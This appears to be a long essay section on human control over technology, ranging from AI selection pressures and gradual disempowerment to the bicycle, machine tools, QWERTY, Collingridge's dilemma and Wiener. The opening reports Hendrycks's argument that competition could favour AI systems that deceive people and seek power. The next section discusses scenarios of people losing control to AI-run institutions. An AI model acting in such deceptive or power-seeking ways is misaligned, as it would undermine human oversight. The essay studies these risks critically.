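Competition may select among AI systems as well as among the societies that use them. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks argues that natural selection occurs wherever things vary, pass on their traits, and differ in how widely they spread. AI systems meet these conditions, since developers build new models from old ones and copy those that do well. Hendrycks expects companies and armies under competitive pressure to prefer systems that act without waiting for approval. He also expects selection to favour systems that deceive people and gain power, even if no developer wants those traits.

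The main objection to Hendrycks's argument is that developers choose which systems to copy, as breeders choose dogs, and breeding made dogs tamer than wolves. Hendrycks can reply that breeders compete too. Some have sold many flat-faced dogs that struggle to breathe, because buyers liked the look. The comparison is therefore reassuring only if developers can reject a system that performs well but behaves badly, and competition may prevent them from doing so.

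### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes how people could lose control of their societies even if no AI system ever seized power. It argues that economies, cultures and states have served people partly because they could not run without human participation.

Consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the American economy, and pay for work has accounted for about 60 per cent of the economy for over a century. Firms supply goods such as coffee to people who have money, and most people have money because firms need their work. If AI systems did the work more cheaply, wages would disappear, and firms would lose much of their reason to supply those goods.

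Culture has similarly depended on people to pass on beliefs and customs, so those that ruin their followers tend to die out. If AI systems wrote, recommended and increasingly read most of what circulates, a harmful idea could keep spreading after it had ruined the people who held it.

States have needed taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues point to *rentier states*, which live on income such as oil revenue and so have less need to listen to their citizens. Even a dictator needs police officers who will turn up for work, and soldiers sometimes refuse to fire on a crowd. A government with automated police and machines that generated its revenue would have less to fear if people refused to cooperate.

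Competition could remove these forms of dependence one at a time, even if each AI system does exactly what its owner asked. A firm that insists on human approval for every decision may lose customers to a faster one, and a state that relies on human soldiers and officials may fall behind its neighbour. Students will be less willing to train for jobs they expect machines to take, which leaves fewer skilled people and makes the machines more necessary.

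People also cannot simply rely on one institution to correct another. A government could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income, but its citizens would then depend on a state that no longer depended on them. People might also miss the best time to act. In a simplified model by Kulveit and colleagues, wages rise at first and then collapse before automation is complete, so workers would be doing well while they still had the power to object.

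In the milder outcome, people stay comfortable but lose their influence. In the worst, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until they can't afford necessities. Under Chin and colleagues' definition of control, even the milder outcome is a loss of control, because people with a good income may still be unable to set or achieve any larger goal.

The historical part of the argument is open to doubt. Landowners needed serfs and slaves but treated them terribly, so being needed did not guarantee good treatment. People also had to be able to withhold what their rulers needed, by striking, refusing taxes or deserting. Nor is being needed always necessary, since many states pay pensions to people whose labour they no longer need. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that pensioners vote, and that ordinary people won the vote partly because states needed their taxes and military service.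 The argument then depends on whether rights that people won while others needed them would last after the need had gone. Norway was already a democracy when it found large oil reserves in 1969 and has remained one, which is mildly encouraging, but it still needs its citizens' work. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) also criticises such scenarios for assuming that technological progress continues without interruption.

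The race between the two firms suggests why this process would be hard to stop. Employers replace clerks through a great many small, lawful decisions that pay off quickly, and it would be hard to say which ones deserve a fine. But only a few companies train the most advanced AI models, and they need data centres that are hard to hide. A society might therefore find it easier to control which systems these companies build than to keep people in their jobs once cheap substitutes are on sale.

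## The view that society and culture decide

Even when rivals force a society to adopt some kind of machine, somebody has to choose the particular design. Since the 1980s many historians and sociologists have studied such choices closely, and they usually conclude that the aims and disputes of the people involved explain a technology's form better than efficiency does.

### The bicycle

*The Social Construction of Facts and Artefacts* (Pinch and Bijker, 1984) set out the research programme that became known as the social construction of technology. Pinch and Bijker took a rule from David Bloor, who had argued that sociologists of science should explain true and false beliefs in the same way. Under this rule, belief in X-rays needs a social explanation just as much as belief in N-rays, which a French physicist announced in 1903 but which do not exist. Applied to machines, the rule means that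 a historian can't explain a design's success by saying that it worked better, because people had to agree on what counted as working. The historian has to explain how they came to agree.

Their main example was the bicycle. The high-wheeled Ordinary of the 1870s, or penny-farthing, had its pedals fixed to the front wheel, so a larger wheel carried the rider farther with each turn of the pedals, about 4.3 metres for a 54-inch wheel. Makers who wanted speed therefore built larger wheels. The rider sat almost on top of the wheel and could easily pitch over the handlebars.

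A *relevant social group* consists of people who give an object the same meaning. For the Ordinary bicycle, *The Social Construction of Technology as a Heuristics for Research* lists producers, young athletic riders, women cyclists and people who opposed cycling altogether. According to IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2022), young men enjoyed riding it for sport and to show off, while women and older men wanted safe transport. The same bicycle was thrilling to one group and dangerous to another, which Pinch and Bijker called *interpretive flexibility*. Each group therefore wanted inventors to solve a different problem.

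*Closure* comes when the groups stop arguing and accept one design as simply "the bicycle". Advertisers sometimes bring it about by announcing that a problem no longer exists, as makers of safer models did. Closure can also come when people find that a design solves a different problem. John Dunlop saw his air-filled tyre as a cure for vibration. According to *The Social Construction*, a set of university course notes, few people liked the tyre at first, and sporting cyclists, who did not care about vibration, changed their minds when it proved faster. By 1898 people took air tyres and the low diamond-shaped frame for granted.

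A determinist could say that the chain decided the outcome. If a chain turns the back wheel 1.8 times for each turn of the pedals, a 30-inch wheel covers as much ground as a 54-inch wheel driven directly, so good chains allowed makers to offer both speed and safety. This explains much of the outcome, but not why anyone was looking for a safer bicycle when the best customers enjoyed the danger. The cycling historian Nick Clayton has also challenged Pinch and Bijker's account of the facts, so the case is better as an illustration of their method than as proof of it.

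The bicycle's history also suggests that people can shape a technology without controlling it. Dunlop wanted comfort, the racers wanted speed, and the makers wanted sales. Nobody set out to produce the bicycle of 1898, and the definition of control used by Chin and colleagues excludes good results that nobody aimed at.

### Who programs the machine tool?

In the next case, one group did know what it wanted. In *Social choice in machine design*, Noble (1979) studied machine tools, which cut metal into parts. Skilled machinists traditionally guided these tools with cranks and levers. After the Second World War, engineers developed two ways to automate this work.

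With *record-playback*, which General Electric and a few other firms developed in 1946 and 1947, a machinist made the first part while a magnetic tape recorded the machine's movements. Playing the tape back produced identical parts. With *numerical control*, programmers turned an engineering drawing into a mathematical path for the cutting tool, and then turned that path into hundreds or thousands of coded instructions. The machinist no longer had to supply the knowledge of how to make the part. John Parsons, a Michigan manufacturer of helicopter rotor blades, sold the idea to the United States Air Force in 1949, and engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) did most of the research.

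Numerical control won, and Noble gives much of the credit to the Air Force. It spent at least $62 million on the technology over ten years. In 1955 it agreed to buy numerically controlled machines for its stockpile, when the only complete one was in the MIT laboratory, and it paid to install more than a hundred in its contractors' factories. It also pushed the industry to adopt APT, a programming language that required large computers and skilled programmers. Small workshops, unlike aircraft firms, could not pass these costs on to the government.

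Noble also thinks managers wanted to take control away from machinists. In 1946 machinists led the biggest strike in General Electric's history, and the company's automation project began soon afterwards. One visitor to a record-playback demonstration asked for a machine that would do "what we say, not what we do". An engineer who worked on both systems told Noble that record-playback left the machinist in charge of speed and output, while numerical control put management in charge.

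Such choices continued after the machines arrived. Noble asked two managers at a Connecticut plant why their operators could not write the simpler programs themselves. They said the operators wouldn't know how to set the cutting speeds, then that they wouldn't understand the programming language. Noble pointed out that the operators were already doing much of this. Eventually one manager admitted that the managers did not want the operators to do it. Another company let operators work without foremen or a punch clock and gave them some training in programming. Morale improved and the workers spoiled fewer parts, but the company ended the experiment after a few years.

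Noble concedes that record-playback could not make the most complex aircraft parts, so the Air Force had a sound technical reason to choose numerical control for those. His argument is stronger for ordinary work, where he says record-playback was just as accurate. British experience supports him on the importance of Air Force money. Hamilton (1997) describes four British projects of the mid-1950s to automate machine tools. Their developers abandoned all four because the expected market did not appear. But British managers presumably also wanted control over their workers, so wanting control was not enough to make numerical control succeed.

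*David F. Noble* (2011), an obituary in Technology and Culture, reports that the historian Merritt Roe Smith admired Noble's research but thought he neglected economic explanations. In an exchange of letters about Noble's later book, Kuttner and Fallows both doubted that numerical control had to deprive workers of their skills. Kuttner, who owned a small tool company, wrote that the large aerospace firms had fewer than 10 per cent of the installed machines, and that the technology had the opposite effect in small workshops. This objection is awkward for a critic of determinism, but Noble had partly answered it in the 1979 essay, where he argued that the people who choose a design cannot settle its effects, because workers and managers go on fighting over how to use it.

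### Williams on television

The Welsh critic Raymond Williams thought that both determinists and many of their opponents misunderstood invention. In *Television: Technology and Cultural Form* (1974), he criticised the common story that scientists and engineers happened to invent television, which then changed the world, and a milder one in which society merely makes use of whatever inventors produce. Both stories treat research as something that goes on by itself.

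Williams replied that people had sought the components of television for purposes they already understood, many of them military or commercial. Industrial societies had also created a way of living that he called *mobile privatisation*, in which people moved around more, often away from their relatives, and spent more time in self-contained homes. A device that brought news and entertainment into the house suited them. Much the same equipment could support quite different institutions. In the United States private companies sold broadcasting time to advertisers, while Britain gave broadcasting to a public corporation and charged households a licence fee.

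Williams took "determine" to mean setting limits and exerting pressure, so he didn't conclude that society decides everything. People could still act in different ways within the limits. For example, a manufacturer with millions of sets to sell exerts pressure on broadcasting policy, but a parliament can still reject its proposals.

### Who controls culture?

Some writers do treat culture as decisive. Green, in *Technological determinism is wrong*, holds that technology is always a second-order factor and that culture is the key to change. In her account, the computer entered a world already prepared for it. Suspicion between the United States and the Soviet Union after 1945 led to enormous investment in weapons and space travel, which paid for much of early computing.

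Many people find this view more hopeful than technological determinism, but it may leave them with no more control, because nobody is in charge of a culture. If the valley in our example got automatic gates because its people trust machines more than officials, an engineer who prefers hand-operated gates has nobody to appeal to. Even the council can't help her much, because its members grew up in the same culture. The anthropologist Leslie White accepted this conclusion in 1948, when he called human control over civilization an "anthropocentric illusion". He thought that technology drove culture and that culture made people what they were, which made him both a technological and a cultural determinist.

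Tudge and Schmitt (2026), in *Acting Upon Us*, argue that if people construct technology socially, they can reconstruct it. That doesn't follow without a further argument. English spelling is entirely a human construction, yet nobody has managed to remove the silent "b" from "lamb". People may be unable to change something they made together, because each has to go along with what the others do.

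Noble (2011) draws a similarly discouraging conclusion in *Forces of Production*, which grew out of his machine-tool research. He had hoped to help trade unions by showing that other machines were possible. In his preface to the reissue, he says that lasting alternatives require a change in social relations first, and that American unions had lost their strength by the time he finished the book. On his account, someone who designs a better machine can do little with it until the balance of power changes.

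Still, people sometimes change a culture on purpose. About 42 per cent of American adults smoked in 1965, and fewer than 12 per cent did in 2022, after decades of health warnings, taxes and bans. A government that wants to change what people expect of technology might also need decades, and the technology may already be widespread by then.

The sociologist William Ogburn built his theory around such delays. In *Social Change* (1922) he argued that tools and machines usually change first and that laws and customs adjust later, after an interval he called *cultural lag*. Factory machinery was injuring large numbers of American workers by about 1870, but the states began passing laws to compensate them only in about 1910. Until then, an injured worker usually had to prove in court that the employer was at fault.

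Ogburn's example is also evidence that the lag does not depend only on the machines. Germany introduced compulsory accident insurance in 1884, while Mississippi passed its compensation law in 1948. Factories were dangerous in both places, so politics must explain much of the gap of more than sixty years between the laws. The word "lag" also implies that society should catch up. One could equally say that factory owners introduced the machines too early, before anybody had arranged to pay for the injuries. Ogburn later allowed that ideas could change before technology did, which makes the theory more plausible but less informative about what causes change.

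### When people believe that something is inevitable

If culture matters this much, belief in technological determinism may affect which technologies people build. Sally Wyatt, a scholar of technology, argued in 2008 that her colleagues had been too quick to declare determinism dead, because managers and politicians still use it to justify their decisions. A manager who blames layoffs on new software, for example, doesn't have to defend them as a choice. Hecht and Allen's remark about the effects of believing in determinism applies to such cases.

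Opponents of a technology may give up if they think it is inevitable. MIT Technology Review's *Prophets of Inevitability* (1998) warned that people who ought to help decide how schools and clinics use technology may see no point in fighting over it. This is plausible, but people can accept an invention as inevitable and still resist some of its effects. The historian G. Pascal Zachary, writing in Technology and Society, criticises the American senator Bernie Sanders for describing AI in a speech as an outside force that acts on society. Yet in the same speech Sanders proposed a 32-hour working week with no loss of pay and higher taxes on the wealthy. He seems to have conceded some control over how AI is developed, but not over how it is used.

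Belief can also attract money. The political theorist Jodi Dean argues in *The inevitability fetish* that AI companies have to call their technology inevitable, because otherwise investors would not pay for the computers and energy needed to build it. Suppose, for example, that a project needs ten investors to put in $10 million each. If all ten invest, each gets back $20 million, but if anyone stays out, the others lose their money. Investing is then worthwhile for anyone who sees more than a 50 per cent chance that all the others will join. A confident speech with no new facts about the technology could get the project built by raising everyone's estimate from 40 to 60 per cent.

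Dean also points out that calling AI "inevitable" can combine several claims: that nobody can stop it, that nobody should stop it, and that everyone should build it as fast as possible. Only the first is about inevitability, and it doesn't imply the third. Hardly anybody concludes, for example, that we should hasten death because it is inevitable.

*Moore's law* is the best-known example of a self-fulfilling forecast in technology. In 1965 the engineer Gordon Moore predicted that the number of components on a computer chip would double every year, and in 1975 he changed this to every two years. Chipmakers and their suppliers later planned their research around the expected rate, partly because each firm assumed that its rivals would keep up with it. The forecast therefore helped coordinate the work that made it come true. But progress slowed in the 2010s as shrinking the components further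 became much harder, even though the industry still had strong reasons to want the forecast to hold.

Belief in a technology can also fail completely to bring about its success. In the 1960s many airlines expected supersonic aircraft to take over long-distance travel, and they reserved more than seventy Concordes. Only fourteen entered commercial service, with two airlines. In Merton's example of a bank run, customers can ruin a sound bank just by expecting it to fail and withdrawing their money, but an aircraft also has to fly at a price that passengers will pay.

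The atomic bomb, in Zachary's account, is a stronger example of a belief starting a race. In 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that recent physics could lead to extremely powerful bombs and pointing out German activity. Germany never made a sustained effort to build one, but the United States did, largely because its scientists feared that Germany would build one first. By the end of 1944 Allied investigators had found that there was no German bomb, but the American project continued. The mistaken belief therefore explains why the project began much better than why it continued.

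Showing that belief matters for AI would require cases in which the technical prospects were similar but beliefs differed. Researchers could tell randomly chosen investors or officials that a technology is inevitable, give the rest only the technical facts, and compare their decisions. Records of decisions that changed after such a claim, with no new evidence about the technology, would also help. Zachary and Dean offer neither kind of evidence. Investors may have put money into AI because they believed it was inevitable or because they expected people to buy the products, and we can't tell which from their spending alone.

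### Resistance and the "social singularity"

A forecast of inevitable change can also provoke people to stop that change. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, the philosopher Petr Jedlička raises this possibility in criticizing scenarios in which AI risks build gradually. He discusses Kulveit and colleagues' argument that people could slowly lose their influence, and the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh's scenario in which smaller harms, such as manipulation, surveillance and job losses, accumulate until society collapses.

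Jedlička objects that these scenarios contain only *positive feedback*, in which each harm makes further harm more likely, and leave out *negative feedback*, in which harm leads people to act against its cause. Suppose, for example, that people start with 100 points of influence and lose 2 in the first year. If each year's loss is 20 per cent larger than the last, they will have lost about half their influence after ten years. If resistance makes each year's loss 20 per cent smaller, the total loss will never exceed 10 points.

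Jedlička expects resistance to become organised. People who lose work or independence may form movements against AI, while employees and investors who depend on the industry defend it. He mentions the English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, the farm labourers who destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s, and the American screenwriters who went on strike in 2023 and demanded rules on AI. Some responses will be personal. A person who feels restricted by an AI companion or carer may rebel against it, while another may grow attached to it and want everyone to have one. He also expects Europe, China and the United States to follow different paths because their institutions differ.

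Jedlička's term *social singularity* refers to the point at which people's reactions to the AI they expect become strong enough to change how AI is developed or governed. The term is modelled on the *technological singularity*, a hypothetical moment when AI progress transforms civilization. His main point is that the social upheaval could come first. If enough people believe that superhuman AI is close, they may prevent it from arriving, which would make the prediction self-defeating.

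The historical examples support him only in part. The British government sent thousands of soldiers against the textile workers and made machine-breaking punishable by death, and the machines stayed. The farm labourers did better, and Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé, the historians whose work Jedlička cites, judged theirs the most effective machine-breaking movement of the century because many farmers were slow to bring threshing machines back. The workers in both revolts had some power because their labour was still needed. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI could remove that source of power, so past resistance may be a poor guide to resistance after most jobs have gone.

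Jedlička could reply that people will not wait that long, since his theory is about what they do in anticipation. The disagreement is then about whether people can organise while employers and governments still depend on them. This is harder if wages rise at first, as they do in the model by Kulveit and colleagues. Jedlička doesn't say what conditions would make resistance succeed, and he accepts that events could follow the gradual scenarios for years before a sudden revolt. His critique gives good reasons to doubt a smooth decline, but he doesn't estimate how likely people are to prevent one.

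### Objections to the case studies

Winner shares many of these scholars' suspicions of determinism. In *Do Artifacts have Politics?*, he calls the study of social circumstances a needed corrective to people who write about the computer's effects without asking who built it and why. But he thinks it can distract from the machines themselves. His example is a mechanical tomato harvester that researchers at the University of California developed in the 1940s and later improved. It was expensive and suited large farms, and the number of Californian tomato growers fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973. The machine could have this effect without anyone having planned it.

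Winner made a broader attack in a 1993 essay, "Upon Opening the Black Box and Finding It Empty". He complained that social constructivists explain where technologies come from but lose interest in what the technologies do to people. They also study the groups that take part in a dispute and tend to miss those who never had a say. In our dam example, the engineers, farmers and insurers would all leave records, but the people camping below the dam might not. And because constructivists treat every group's view neutrally, their method gives no grounds for saying that the wrong design won.

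Later work answers some of this. *The Social Construction of Technology* proposes adding ideas from organisational sociology and political economy, which would help explain why some groups have more influence than others. *Social Constructivism for Philosophers of Technology* distinguishes strong from mild constructivism. The distinction matters because constructivism, as *Rethinking the Social Construction of Technology through 'Following the Actors'* summarises it, holds that there are as many artefacts as there are interpretations. This is hard to believe if taken literally, since a rider who hits a stone on a penny-farthing goes over the handlebars whatever anyone thinks of the machine. A mild constructivist can accept this and still say that people had to decide how much the danger mattered.

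Winner's complaint about usefulness is harder to answer. In a later essay that Zachary quotes, he says that these methods are good for reconstructing past choices but "distinctly impotent" for questions that societies face now. Because the arguments about the bicycle have survived, a historian can see that its form was not yet settled in 1880. It is much harder to tell which features of today's AI systems people could still change, and we can know that somebody chose those features without knowing who could choose differently.

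Dafoe's point about scale is also an objection to these case studies, since competition may later eliminate most workshops that decide differently. The bicycle is a weak test of his theory, because keeping the penny-farthing was unlikely to make any country lose a war. Machine tools are a better test. Rivalry with the Soviet Union helps explain why the Air Force wanted aircraft parts that machinists could not make by older methods. It doesn't explain why managers in Connecticut kept their operators from writing simple programs, since letting them do so would not have reduced aircraft production.

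## The view that control shrinks as a technology spreads

Several scholars, generalising from cases like the bicycle, think people have wide choice over a technology while it is new and much less once others have built their work and habits around it. In 1880 a few determined riders and makers could still change what people meant by a bicycle, but by 1898 they would have had to win over manufacturers, repairers and many satisfied customers. On this view, determinists and their critics can both be right about the same technology at different times.

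### Collingridge's dilemma

The British scholar David Collingridge gave this view its best-known form in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). People can avoid a technology's harms only if they know about them and can change the technology. Early on, change is easy, but nobody knows enough about the harms to justify it. Later the harms are plain, but by then, Collingridge wrote, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

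Collingridge's example was the car. In 1908 a government could easily have changed the car's design or the rules for its use, but could not have foreseen the air pollution it would cause. Now anyone can measure the pollution, but the car is hard to change because shops, suburbs and jobs depend on driving. Collingridge called this *entrenchment*. Once other technologies have been adapted to the first one, changing it means changing them too.

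The car also shows that people can know more about a technology's harms early on than Collingridge suggested. Workers making leaded petrol died in 1924. The next year, when the fuel had been on sale for only about two years, doctors warned that exhaust fumes might poison the public. The United States did not begin to remove the lead until the 1970s. Collingridge had a partial explanation for such delays, which Genus and Stirling call the "Kehoe" problem. When a few experts dominate a field, a society can fail to act on early warnings. Robert Kehoe was the leading authority on environmental lead in the 1930s, and his findings led to a mistaken limit for safe exposure.

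Collingridge's remedy for the dilemma was to make decisions *corrigible*, or easy to correct, because he thought better forecasts could not solve it. People should be able to discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, and the mistake should do little damage before they correct it. He distrusted projects with long construction times, large units, heavy capital costs and specialised infrastructure. His case studies included nuclear power, tower blocks and the space shuttle.

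Suppose a town can build either one dam for $500 million or ten small flood basins, one a year, for $60 million each. The dam's faults will show only when it is finished. The basins cost $100 million more in total, but if the approach is mistaken, the town will find out after three basins and will have lost $180 million instead of $500 million.

Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, objects that nobody can decide how much to pay for corrigibility without the forecasts that Collingridge rejected. In the example, the basins are cheaper on average only if the chance of a mistake is above about 24 per cent. Collingridge argued that people can judge how flexible a system is by examining it alone. That tells the town which option is easier to correct, but not whether the difference is worth $100 million. I think Croy is right, although the town only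 has to judge whether more than about a quarter of such projects fail, not forecast what will go wrong.

Croy also points out that technologies differ in how new they are. People could foresee the effects of electric cars in 1990 far better than those of cars in 1908. He therefore proposes a weaker rule, that some of the options under development should always be corrigible.

### Momentum in electric power

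Thomas Hughes, from whom Dafoe took his British example, studied how this resistance to change builds up, mainly in the electricity systems of the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. Understanding Society's *Thomas Hughes on electric power as a sociotechnical system* (2020) explains that he did not think technology drives itself. A power system includes engineers, investors, regulators and customers as well as generators, and its *momentum* comes largely from what these people have at stake.

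Much of the growth has a sound technical reason. If a factory district needs 8 megawatts at noon and 2 in the evening, and a residential district needs the reverse, two separate companies must build 16 megawatts of capacity between them, but one company serving both needs only 10. A company that expands can therefore undercut its neighbours. *Momentum*, an essay on the concept, adds that large companies also tend to buy their smaller suppliers and try to control the unions, which protects them from disruption.

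Expansion then creates commitments that are hard to undo. Investors have lent money against equipment that will last for decades, universities train engineers in the established methods, and customers own motors that work properly only on the local current. Forecasts can add to these commitments through what Collingridge called the *hedging circle*. Planners who fear a shortage build for a generous estimate of demand, and customers use more because supply is plentiful, which makes the estimate seem correct.

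Japan's grid still runs at two frequencies because in the 1890s Tokyo bought German generators that ran at 50 cycles a second and Osaka bought American ones that ran at 60. Each half of the country then built on its own standard. After the 2011 earthquake and tsunami shut down power stations in the east, the west could send only about one gigawatt, because all the power had to pass through a few converter stations. Japan has since built more converters, which is far cheaper than re-equipping half the country.

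Hughes thought that chance events, catastrophes and changes of conviction could together overcome the momentum of even a mature system and redirect it. Parliament redirected one when it legislated for the British grid, but the local companies had used different frequencies, and the country did not finish moving to a single frequency until after the Second World War.

American utilities lost their monopoly on generation in a less orderly way. For decades they had cut prices by building larger plants, but this had largely stopped working by the 1970s, and then fuel prices jumped. A 1978 law required utilities to buy electricity from certain independent producers, which proved able to compete. The system's momentum had depended partly on falling costs, so it was easier to redirect once costs rose.

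### How chance can settle the outcome

In *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989), the economist W. Brian Arthur showed that people can lose control over a technology's development even if nobody has power over anyone else and everyone chooses sensibly. In his model, two new technologies, A and B, compete for adopters, who arrive one at a time and make one permanent choice. Each adopter is equally likely to be an R, who prefers A, or an S, who prefers B.

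Suppose each type's favourite is worth 2 units more to it than the other technology. Both technologies also have *increasing returns*, which means that they become more valuable as more people adopt them, perhaps because engineers learn from experience. Say each earlier adopter adds 0.1 units. If *a* people have chosen A and *b* have chosen B, an S who arrives next compares

- A, worth 0.1*a*
- B, worth 2 + 0.1*b*

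A is better for an S adopter if 0.1(*a* − *b*) is greater than 2, which means A leads by more than 20 adopters. Until then every R chooses A and every S chooses B, so the lead goes up or down by one as if by coin toss. At a lead of exactly 20 an S is indifferent, and we assume she chooses B. Once the lead reaches 21, even the S adopters choose A, so the lead grows with every arrival. The same happens in reverse if B gets 21 ahead.

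A long enough series of coin tosses is certain to reach one limit or the other. If the two technologies start level, this takes 441 adopters on average, and each is equally likely to win. If A leads by 7, its chance of winning is two in three. Someone who knew everybody's preferences exactly could predict that one technology would take the whole market from some point on, but not which one.

If a government prefers B and pays everyone who adopts it 1 unit, an S now prefers B by 3 units and an R prefers A by only 1. So A needs a lead of 31 to take the market, while B needs only 11. How much the payments help B depends on when they start.

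| A's lead when payments start | B's chance of winning without payments | B's chance with payments |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 74% |
| 15 | 14% | 38% |
| 25 | 0% | 14% |
| 40 | 0% | 0% |

If A leads by 500, the government has to pay more than 48 units to persuade even an S to choose B.

Neither technology is better overall in this version, so chance determines only which half of the adopters is disappointed. But the worse technology can also win. For example, if A is always worth 10 units to everyone, while B is worth 8 at first and gains 0.1 with each adopter, B would overtake A after 20 adopters. But the first person chooses A, and so does everyone after her. This is *lock-in*, a state in which switching would leave any user who switched alone worse off, even if all would gain by switching together.

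Arthur limited this claim in the working-paper version, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983), which notes that many technologies have diminishing returns. Hydroelectric power, for instance, becomes more expensive as people use up the best dam sites, so a rival can catch up. Two technologies can also share a market if both eventually stop improving. The model leaves out adopters who wait and companies that sell at a loss to early customers to build a lead. Arthur wrote that researchers still had to show whether any real part of the economy behaved this way.

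### The keyboard dispute

The most famous candidate is QWERTY, the keyboard on which most people type English. *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) explains that the American printer Christopher Sholes rearranged the keys on his early typewriter because the metal arms that carried the letters kept jamming. The gunmakers Remington took over the machine in 1873 and made the last changes, which put all the letters of "TYPE WRITER" in the top row, where salesmen could type them quickly. At the start of the 1880s, the United States probably had not many more than 5,000 QWERTY machines.

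Other inventors soon built typewriters that did not jam, and some had a more convenient layout. But touch typing, which arrived late in the 1880s, used Remington's QWERTY keyboard from the start. David gives three reasons why QWERTY then became the standard. Typists' skills and machines had to match, which he calls *technical interrelatedness*. There were *economies of scale*, because each office that bought QWERTY machines gave typists more reason to learn the layout, and trained typists gave offices more reason to buy the machines. And investments in skill were *quasi-irreversible*, because a typist could not easily learn a new layout, whereas a manufacturer could rearrange its keys cheaply. By the mid-1890s manufacturers were adapting their machines to the typists.

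David thought the industry had settled on the wrong layout. His main evidence was the keyboard that August Dvorak and W. L. Dealey patented in 1932. He cited United States Navy experiments from the 1940s in which the gain in efficiency repaid the cost of retraining within ten days.

Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, replied that they had found "virtually no evidence" that QWERTY was inferior. The Navy's result looks much weaker given Dvorak's involvement. He was the Navy's efficiency expert, as the Library of Congress (2023) notes, and he wrote the report himself, according to the radio commentary *Dvorak keyboard* (2005). The government tried his keyboard again in 1956 and decided to keep QWERTY. Ergonomic studies that Liebowitz and Margolis cite put the Dvorak keyboard ahead by only about 2 to 6 per cent.

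Whether retraining is worthwhile depends heavily on how much faster the new layout is. Suppose retraining takes 100 hours and a typist types for 20 hours a week. If the new layout makes her 74 per cent faster, the improvement the Navy reported, she recovers the time in about 12 weeks. If it makes her 5 per cent faster, she needs about two years. A typist who declines to switch for the smaller gain may have calculated that it does not justify the retraining.

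Liebowitz and Margolis seem to have the stronger argument about which layout is superior. *Battle of the Keys* (2021), by Jane Takes On History, describes an experiment by Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan that also found no case in which people stayed with an inferior product. However, a few people in a laboratory can coordinate more easily than a whole profession. David's separate claim, that early accidents influenced which layout won, has held up better. Kay (2011), in *Separating Myth from Probability*, found strong support for it, while Kay (2013), in *Lock in, Path Dependence, and the Internationalization of QWERTY*, concluded that the layout suited its early users well.

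Today's keyboards are a poor example of lock-in, because anyone can switch a computer to Dvorak in its settings without waiting for others. The main obstacle is the trouble of retraining. Japan's two frequencies fit the definition much better, since no household in Osaka can change to 50 cycles alone.

### What would lock in a monitoring system

David's three causes apply readily to systems that monitor for danger. If the river authority buys its flood-warning software from a company whose gauges report in a format no other program can read, authorities upstream have a reason to buy the same software, because they need to exchange readings. A railway gains in much the same way from using its neighbours' track gauge, the example in *path dependence*. Each new customer also gives the software company more floods to learn from. So far this is Arthur's model, with dams as the adopters.

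Other obstacles to removing the software would arise even if the authority were the company's only customer. After a year the software has proved unreliable, and false alarms cost the town $300,000 a year. Removing it would cost $100,000, which the council would recover in four months. Ten years later the authority has dismissed the people who used to watch the river, and replacing them would cost $900,000. Ending the long contract it has also signed would cost another $500,000. Removal would now take five years to pay for itself, which is longer than many councils stay in office. If parliament has meanwhile required every dam above a town to have an automatic warning system, the council cannot remove the software without replacing it.

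Dismissing the river watchers also removes a check on the software, because they kept their own log, which anyone who doubted the software could compare with its output. Collingridge assumed that people learn more about a technology's harms as it spreads. But when a monitoring system replaces the people who could check it, the authority may lose the ability to discover mistakes as well as the ability to correct them.

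Some of these ties cost little to avoid at the start. The authority can insist on an open data format and a short contract, and parliament can put an expiry date on the legal duty. Keeping the watchers costs far more, because the software may have been meant to save their wages. This is Croy's problem again. An authority might reasonably keep only two or three watchers.

### Why timing matters

If control shrinks as a technology spreads, the same law, with the same backers and funding, should achieve much more in the technology's third year than in its thirtieth. Neither kind of determinist expects this. A strict technological determinist thinks early intervention will make no lasting difference, because the same technology will arrive anyway. A cultural determinist thinks people will get the change they want whenever enough of them, or the most powerful of them, want it. Arthur called timing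 "all-important" where returns increase and thought it mattered little where they diminish. Researchers could test the prediction by comparing countries that introduced similar rules when different shares of the population already used a technology.

Late intervention can still work if someone can move everyone at once. Arthur's simplest example of lock-in was the side of the road people drive on, since no driver can change sides alone. Sweden changed sides in a single night in September 1967, although 83 per cent of voters had opposed the change in a referendum twelve years earlier. The government still had control, though it had to replace road signs and buses and would have paid less in 1920.

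People also get new chances to change a technology when contracts expire or equipment wears out, so its age is only a rough guide to how much they can still change. A more serious difficulty is that people know least at the best time to act. In the model, early payments raise B's chance of winning from 50 to 74 per cent whether or not B is the better technology. In 1880, the few thousand typewriters in use would have been cheap to replace, but hardly anyone had a reason to care how the letters were arranged.

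## The view that some systems are too complex or too fast to control

A society could choose a technology freely, and at the right moment, and still be unable to control it once it is running. Some engineers and sociologists trace this to the structure of the system. The system may act faster than people can work out what it is doing, or its parts may interact in ways nobody foresaw.

### A machine faster than its overseer

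Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, rejected two assumptions that many people held in the 1950s: that a machine could produce only what its designers had put into it, and that people could therefore always interfere with it. An IBM checkers program learned from its past games which features of a position went with winning, and after 10 to 20 hours of training it could beat the man who had programmed it.

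Wiener accepted that people may eventually be able to understand any machine they build, but argued that their criticism comes too late if they understand it only after it has finished its task. He compared the machine's overseers to patients with locomotor ataxia, who have healthy muscles but cannot stand because they cannot sense the position of their bodies.

The engineer at our dam has the same problem. Water pours out at 400 cubic metres a second for 260 seconds before she can know that a gauge is faulty, a total of 104,000 cubic metres. If the gates could release only 40 cubic metres a second for the first five minutes, the same fault would release about a tenth as much water.

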